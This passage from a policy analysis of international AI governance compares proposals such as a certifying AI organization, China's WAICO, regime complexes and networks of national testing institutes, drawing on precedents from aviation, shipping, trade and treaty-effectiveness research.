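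WAICO is nearly the opposite of what Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommended. They wanted an informal body, based in a neutral country, to work on regulation from the start. WAICO has a treaty and a permanent seat, but its host is one of the two leading AI powers, and regulation does not appear to be its first task. If that doesn't change, WAICO will put no pressure on a member with weak AI rules.

WAICO's supporters stress the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. At the conference that followed the signing, Chinese President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and China promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful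 of countries or a handful of companies." A poor country may see more immediate value in training and access than in an audit of its AI regulator, especially if it has no AI developers to regulate.

### Coordinating the organizations that already exist

Many international bodies already deal with some part of AI. In 2019 Luke Kemp, then at the University of Cambridge, and six colleagues sent a proposal for new AI agencies to a UN panel on digital cooperation. One agency, a coordinator, would connect existing efforts to govern AI and prompt governments to negotiate treaties on neglected subjects. It would leave most of the rule-making to others.

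*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to examine when one central body works better than several. It treats centralization as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralized under the WTO, for example, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. The paper compares the two arrangements on six criteria: political power, efficiency and participation, speed and adaptability, the strictness of the rules, forum shopping, and policy coordination.

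The first two favor a central body. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate environmental bodies have sometimes worked against one another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol added to a problem that governments were trying to solve under another treaty. The parties did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

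Separate organizations also cost more. Governments have to travel to more meetings and write more reports, which is hardest for poor countries and small civil society groups. In AI, each organization would also have to hire machine-learning experts, who are scarce and expensive.

Smaller or less formal arrangements have tended to reach agreement faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while the 125 parties to the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO itself. Still, Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be slow, partly because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know far more about the technology than most governments do.

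A central body may also adapt badly. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s, and critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. If one global AI organization failed, many policies could fail with it, and governments might lose faith in later proposals. Several separate bodies are less likely to all fail at once. But how brittle a central body is depends on its design, as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge, and founders can plan for periodic renegotiation or set an expiry date. ICAO and the IMO can also update their rules without a new treaty, ICAO through its amendment procedure and the IMO through tacit acceptance.

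The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules matters most for certification. Negotiators removed most of the legal obligations from the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later withdrew anyway. A certifying body could also have to choose between setting strict standards and having important countries as members. Separate agreements would at least let a government accept rules on one subject and refuse them on another.

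Forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners and sympathetic governments moved landmine negotiations out of slow disarmament talks, which led to the treaty banning landmines.

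A central body can coordinate policy by preventing conflicting mandates, but separate organizations sometimes coordinate on their own, as several did when parties to the UN climate convention asked them to help cut emissions. Regional and sectoral trade treaties took decades to come together in the WTO.

Cihon and colleagues do not settle whether AI governance should be centralized. They argue that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be best, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, take steps to cooperate and fill gaps without being told to. The OECD's observatory or a UN coordinating board could review the results, and governments could then decide whether to centralize. This approach avoids a premature choice, but the paper sets no threshold for action,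 so a government that opposes central rules could always ask for more monitoring.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more firmly for several institutions. It predicts a "regime complex" for AI, a set of overlapping bodies with none in overall charge, that would have four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonizing regulation, sharing benefits, and promoting collective security. Some of the bodies would admit all countries, some only like-minded ones, and some would include companies and civil society. Governments could begin with nonbinding agreements where a treaty was not feasible.

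Carnegie Endowment raises three objections to copying ICAO and the IMO:

- **AI is a general-purpose technology.** Like electricity, it may affect every part of society. The World Health Organization should work on medical AI and ICAO on AI in aviation, because they know those fields.
- **Governments alone run ICAO and the IMO, but companies build most AI.** The International Labour Organization offers another model, since employers and workers join governments in its decisions.
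- **Both depend on treaties with nearly universal membership.** Rivalry between the West, China and Russia makes such a treaty hard to negotiate, and the US Senate might not ratify it.

The first objection is stronger against a single agency for all uses of AI than against the IAIO, which would focus on frontier models and could leave medical devices to health regulators. The second is also less serious for the IAIO, because its designers want experts and civil society on its board. The third applies to any plan for a global treaty, but the IAIO could begin with a small group of countries and might not need a treaty.

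Without a central authority, a gap between two organizations may be no one's responsibility, and governments are harder to hold to account. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges this and warns that dissatisfied countries may set up rival bodies. WAICO could be one, although Guterres attended its signing and welcomed it as a "natural development".

To limit these problems, the paper proposes shared principles and several forms of light monitoring. Countries could report their AI regulations to an international clearinghouse, perhaps at the International Telecommunication Union, much as WTO members declare their subsidies. They could review one another's records, as they do on human rights at the UN. The Group of Seven could assess how well countries apply the Hiroshima code, the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that it agreed in 2023.

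One suggestion in a Carnegie Endowment paper comes close to certification. A club of like-minded countries could rate jurisdictions, as the Financial Action Task Force does, so that companies would hesitate to operate or invest where standards were low. The pressure would come from investors' decisions rather than trade bans. But the paper warns that rival blocs might copy the method, and that developing countries might see it as another attempt by rich countries to impose their standards. To reduce that risk, it recommends that democracies in the Global South, especially India, help write the standards.

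### Connecting national testing institutes

Peer reviews and ratings depend on people who can judge whether AI systems are safe, and governments have few of them. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) therefore puts expertise before authority. He was responding to the September 2026 call led by Finland and Norway, which leaders of more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, by his count. He supports its demands for mandatory testing and independent evaluation but doubts that a new institution is needed. A handful of companies control most of the computing power, skilled staff and access to the best models, so governments risk depending on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them.

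His alternative comes from how the internet developed. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards that let networks work together, regional registries coordinate the number resources that networks use, and ICANN handles domain names. Each has a limited job, and none runs the internet as a whole.

Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was disorganized. Experts then set up an emergency response center in the United States, but it did not become a world authority. Other countries, companies and universities formed their own teams, and in 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams gave them a way to share information. A flaw that one team found could affect thousands of other networks, so each team had a reason to hear about it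 early.

Komaitis wants AI safety and security institutes, the national bodies that test advanced models, to form a similar network. They would investigate incidents, develop benchmarks and challenge companies' claims. They would use common standards for evaluation, security and reporting, so that a test in London is comparable with one in Nairobi and researchers elsewhere can reproduce a benchmark from Singapore. The institutes would also need controlled access to companies' models and secure ways to share sensitive findings.

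He does not think every country needs a laboratory for frontier models. A researcher in Nairobi may notice problems with a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Cihon and colleagues worry about every organization competing for the same few specialists, but this is less of a problem for the many local questions that require different knowledge. The shortage remains for tests of whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

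A network of AI safety institutes already exists. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of a Meta model as a first step toward common methods. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The new name describes technical cooperation, which is narrower than harmonizing regulation.

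This approach would still include some certification, because Komaitis wants institutes that handle frontier systems to be accredited. An accreditor would check whether an institute had the technical skill and security to test those systems, which is a smaller job than judging a whole country's laws and regulator. In other fields, national accreditation bodies already do this without a world authority by evaluating one another and then accepting results from laboratories the others have approved.

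Testing institutes could also fill a gap in the IAIO plan, under which international staff could not repeat a national regulator's tests. Two institutes with access to the same model could compare their results directly. But deep access would again risk leaking trade secrets, and a government might refuse to let a rival country's institute examine its leading company's models.

The network would have no power to make a government act on what the testers find. If an institute shows that a foreign model is dangerous, it can publish the result and warn other institutes, but the developer's government may still allow the release. Komaitis leaves rules and accountability to national governments, and argues that they cannot use those powers well while they rely on companies for information.

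The internet comparison is weakest on this point. Network operators usually gain when someone finds and fixes a flaw in a system they all use. An AI company may lose sales or have to delay a release if an institute finds a flaw in its model, so it has a reason to limit the access testers need. Komaitis recognizes that AI is much more concentrated than the internet was, and says companies should provide access to their models. Unless national law requires that access, the companies can decide what the institutes can test.

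## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Supporters of a certifying organization and supporters of lighter coordination disagree about how governments and companies would behave. They disagree most about how fast countries can agree on standards, whether the United States and China would accept outside checks, and whether trade restrictions can work on software.

### Can agreed standards keep pace with AI?

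A certifier can't fail anyone until there is an agreed standard. Ho and colleagues favor an international standard-setter, but warn that setting standards tends to be slow, especially when many countries and interest groups are involved. When they wrote in 2023, models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

Existing bodies have been slow. ICAO usually takes about two years to adopt a standard, and even disasters don't speed these bodies up much. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, IMO members adopted a security code for ships and ports in December 2002. It took effect in July 2004, almost 34 months after the attacks. When Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, ICAO's Council took 20 months to adopt a standard for tracking airliners, and the standard did not apply until November 2018.

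The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private federation of national standards bodies, writes voluntary technical standards. It formed a joint AI committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission in 2017. Committees typically revise a standard every five years but can start earlier, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). By 2024 the AI committee had published documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, but few standards dealt specifically with frontier AI.

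Delays of this length matter for a licensing threshold based on computing power. Ho and colleagues cite other research in which costs fall roughly tenfold every two years. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls as fast, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to 10²⁵ after two years, and to about 3 × 10²³ after five, to keep covering models with the same abilities.

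Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO would need agreement only on minimum safety standards, and that governments could settle its structure separately from the standards. The founding agreement could then leave numerical thresholds to a faster procedure, such as the tacit acceptance used for ship rules. Some AI laws already work this way. The European Commission can change the EU's computation threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects, normally within three months. South Korea set its threshold by government decree, so the government can change it without amending the law.

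A fast procedure doesn't help if governments want different rules. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared the laws, guidelines, strategies and bills of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions. They left out the United States and China because they were studying places without a frontier developer. They looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting incidents.

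Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, often drawn from the same few international texts. But only 22% of the provisions were binding. The European Union and Brazil had more than half of the 85 binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none. Governments have largely agreed on which subjects to cover, which soft law might be expected to achieve, but they agree much less on what companies must do.

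Even the two closest regimes, the European Union's and Korea's, set different thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the EU's presumption but outside Korea's category. No other jurisdiction in the sample combines a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical trigger.

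The mapping also shows that many states have no AI regulator to certify, a problem that is easy to miss in the comparison with aviation. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues found working on general-purpose AI, nine were dedicated AI regulators. Eleven jurisdictions had a safety institute or similar testing body, but none of these bodies had enforcement powers. The IAIO would have to help many states build a regulator before it could fairly deny them certification.

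An audit that counted only statutes would also misjudge some countries. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey." The United Arab Emirates' central bank can similarly pressure a bank that ignores its AI guidance, because the bank needs its license. Certification would therefore have to examine what companies do, which takes longer and leaves more room for dispute.

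The kind of standard also affects the chances of agreement. In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) argues that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together in transnational standards organizations, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical AI standards in international organizations. She attributes the difference to the members, the topics they discuss and what each side can gain or lose, but calls her empirical support preliminary. The ISO committee is an example of technical cooperation, since the American standards institute runs its secretariat and Chinese experts take part.

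The IAIO would need both technical and political agreement. Experts could work out how to measure whether a model helps a user make a pathogen. Governments would still have to decide how much help is too much, knowing that their decision might block a domestic company's product.

Fort suggests dividing the work among groups of different sizes. Countries with similar attitudes to risk could set safety thresholds quickly, though outsiders might not accept them. A group that included the United States and China could work on less divisive subjects, such as incident response plans. A global committee would have the most legitimacy but be the slowest, and Fort expects it to have less expertise.

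The European Union and Korea could test the optimistic view with fairly little effort by agreeing on a common threshold and then revising it within a year as models improve. If they can't do this, a larger group that includes the United States and China is unlikely to do better.

### Will the leading AI states join and stay?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI, and he repeated this position at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity.

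China supports international AI governance in principle and has created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua called WAICO a step toward a fair governance framework and described AI as "an international public good." But China has not offered to let foreign auditors assess its own AI regulator, and so far WAICO has mainly promised training and cooperation. Neither China nor the United States was among the first signatories of the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI.

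Kazakhstan has joined both efforts. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI. Two months later he signed the call published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Countries outside the main rivalry may not have to choose a side yet, because neither effort requires much of them. That would change if an import ban excluded Chinese models that a country like Kazakhstan wanted to use.

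Britain, also missing from the first list of signatories, plans to work through the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes both the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations, so the compact would be closer to soft law than to certification. But if the United States and China accepted a compact with real independent checks, that would be evidence that they might eventually accept more.

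Trager and colleagues argue that if one of the two refuses, a smaller group can start, and outsiders would have a reason to join because they might otherwise lose access to the group's markets. The WTO and the IMO have both recently had to deal with a powerful state that opposed their rules.

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and member governments appoint them by consensus. The United States, which accused the body of exceeding its powers, blocked new appointments, leaving only one member in December 2019. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear it, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. The United States filed such an appeal in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its steel and aluminum tariffs.

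In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members partly repaired the system by creating an arbitration arrangement to hear appeals among themselves. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, and by mid-2025 the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting the EU's member states separately. Arbitrators had issued only two awards under it by then, one in a dispute between the European Union and China. So a group of countries can keep rules going without the United States, even if the group includes strategic rivals, but it cannot make the United States follow them. These members were also preserving a court they already valued, which is easier than founding a regulator.

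IMO members disagreed over the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. In April 2025, 63 members voted for the plan, according to SpaceDaily. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025) announced that the US government would not accept an environmental agreement that burdened the country unfairly. In October, shortly before members met to consider adopting the framework, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the energy and transportation secretaries threatened countries that voted for it with visa restrictions, commercial penalties and possible sanctions on officials, TerraDaily reported. They also threatened to bar ships registered in those countries from US ports.

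On October 17, 2025, the Saudi delegation proposed postponing the decision for a year, according to Ship Technology. The motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. Supporters also worried that a narrow win might not last. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* points out that states with more than half of the world's tonnage could have overturned the result. Tacit acceptance speeds up a rule that most shipping states want or can tolerate, but it doesn't overcome organized opposition.

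The delay did not produce agreement. When members met again in the week ending December 4, 2026, most of them, including the European Union and China, still backed the framework, but they approved an outline for a new text instead of voting on it. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single set that would split later, and leaves the numbers undecided. Companies could also meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, rather than paying into a fund for developing countries.

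Members will negotiate the new text in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would start in 2030, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a result could make it harder to write guidelines and set up verification later. Regional rules continue to develop, and the shipowners' main association wants global rules to replace them. Industry support for harmonization, which Trager and colleagues also expect from AI companies, was not enough to prevent the delay.

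The shipping dispute is the more worrying precedent for the IAIO. The United States stopped a common rule by threatening to restrict access to its market, which is also the IAIO's enforcement tool. It could make the same threat against a small group of countries that adopted common rules without a global vote. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory.

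In aviation, US power supported the common standards. Mexico needed the US market, and the United States was willing to enforce ICAO's minimum. A group of AI importers would instead have to pressure the country that supplies many of their models and chips. An American company would lose revenue if the signatories of the September call closed their markets to it. But the signatories' own hospitals and businesses would immediately lose access to its models, and their governments would have to withstand any retaliation.

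The April 2027 shipping talks will again test whether a majority can act over US opposition. A small trial would be more informative for AI. Several large importing countries could require an independent safety evaluation of foreign frontier models and see whether the developers comply and whether the US retaliates.

### Does conditional market access work for software?

Research on treaties gives some support to the case for linking AI rules to trade. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health law in Canada, and colleagues published a broad review of whether treaties achieve their aims. They reviewed 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. The statistical analysis used the 82 higher-quality studies and converted results as different as child labor rates and trade flows into Z-statistics. These show how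 clearly an effect differs from zero but are a poor guide to its practical size.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, security and maritime issues had no measurable effect overall. Among treaties in these five weaker fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association.

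These findings support the IAIO's trade penalties over peer review and public reporting, and suggest that its audits would achieve little without the penalties. They don't show that adding trade penalties would make a safety treaty as successful as a trade treaty. Countries often want the extra trade that a trade agreement brings, whereas under an AI safety agreement they would have to give up some trade. Governments may also put enforcement clauses mainly into agreements they already intend to keep.

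Two other results support the lighter approaches, or at least starting with a small group. Treaties appeared to work less well the more countries negotiated them, possibly because each added country weakened the text. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change governments' behavior, which would be a reason to start a forum before a binding regime is ready.

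Shipping shows both the strength and the limits of restricting access. Inspectors under the Paris Memorandum carry out about 17,000 ship inspections a year, and recently about 4% of them, or nearly 700, have led to detention. Many owners still choose foreign registers, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage. A popular register isn't necessarily lax, partly because detentions hurt its business. In 2025 Panama announced that it would stop registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, after older ships had accounted for most of its fleet's detentions.

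Shipowners who don't need to use ports with strict inspections can avoid this pressure. Hundreds of aging tankers carry sanctioned Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil under obscure or false flags, mostly to buyers who accept such ships. Inspections have therefore improved ordinary shipping without eliminating the worst ships. An AI import ban would probably divide the market similarly, between companies that want legitimate customers and those that can do without them.

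Software is also harder to stop at a border, but when a company sells online access to a model on its own servers, a government can still act against the company, its local customers and the payments between them. After Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks while it changed its privacy practices. Some Italians got around the block by disguising their location, but OpenAI still complied because it wanted the Italian market.

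This pressure largely disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the company had already published the weights of its leading model, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it without DeepSeek's servers. People can modify downloaded weights, pass them on and use them offline, so nobody can recall every copy. That makes a published model harder to control than an unsafe ship, which inspectors can hold in port until the owner repairs it.

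The proposed ban on products made with uncertified AI would be even harder to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell from examining a machine part whether an engineer used a downloaded model to help design it. The importing state would have to rely on company records, whistleblowers and penalties for false declarations.

An AI model can also harm a country that has banned it. Refusing entry to an unsafe aircraft removes most of the risk to a country, but criminals elsewhere can still use a banned, uncertified model to attack its computers. The ban protects against this only if it persuades the developer's government to regulate before anyone publishes or steals the weights.

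Officials can stop advanced chips at a border, and the IAIO plan would also restrict their export. Chips are the better target for preventing a new frontier model, because training one takes a large data center, but restricting them gives less control over a model that has already been trained.

Governments could also apply the requirement to the organizations that use AI. A health ministry could forbid hospitals from using uncertified models, and a bank supervisor could check for them during normal inspections. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance from financial regulators had unusual force because the regulators already supervised the banks and insurers. This method would reach much of the legitimate market, including users of downloaded weights, but not criminals.

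Whether EU rules make AI models safer elsewhere depends largely on whether companies change the model itself or only what they do in the EU market. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork, so stricter European rules need not make the model safer elsewhere. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much, so customers elsewhere would get the safer model too. Testing institutes could check this by buying access to the same model inside and outside the EU and running the same safety tests on both.
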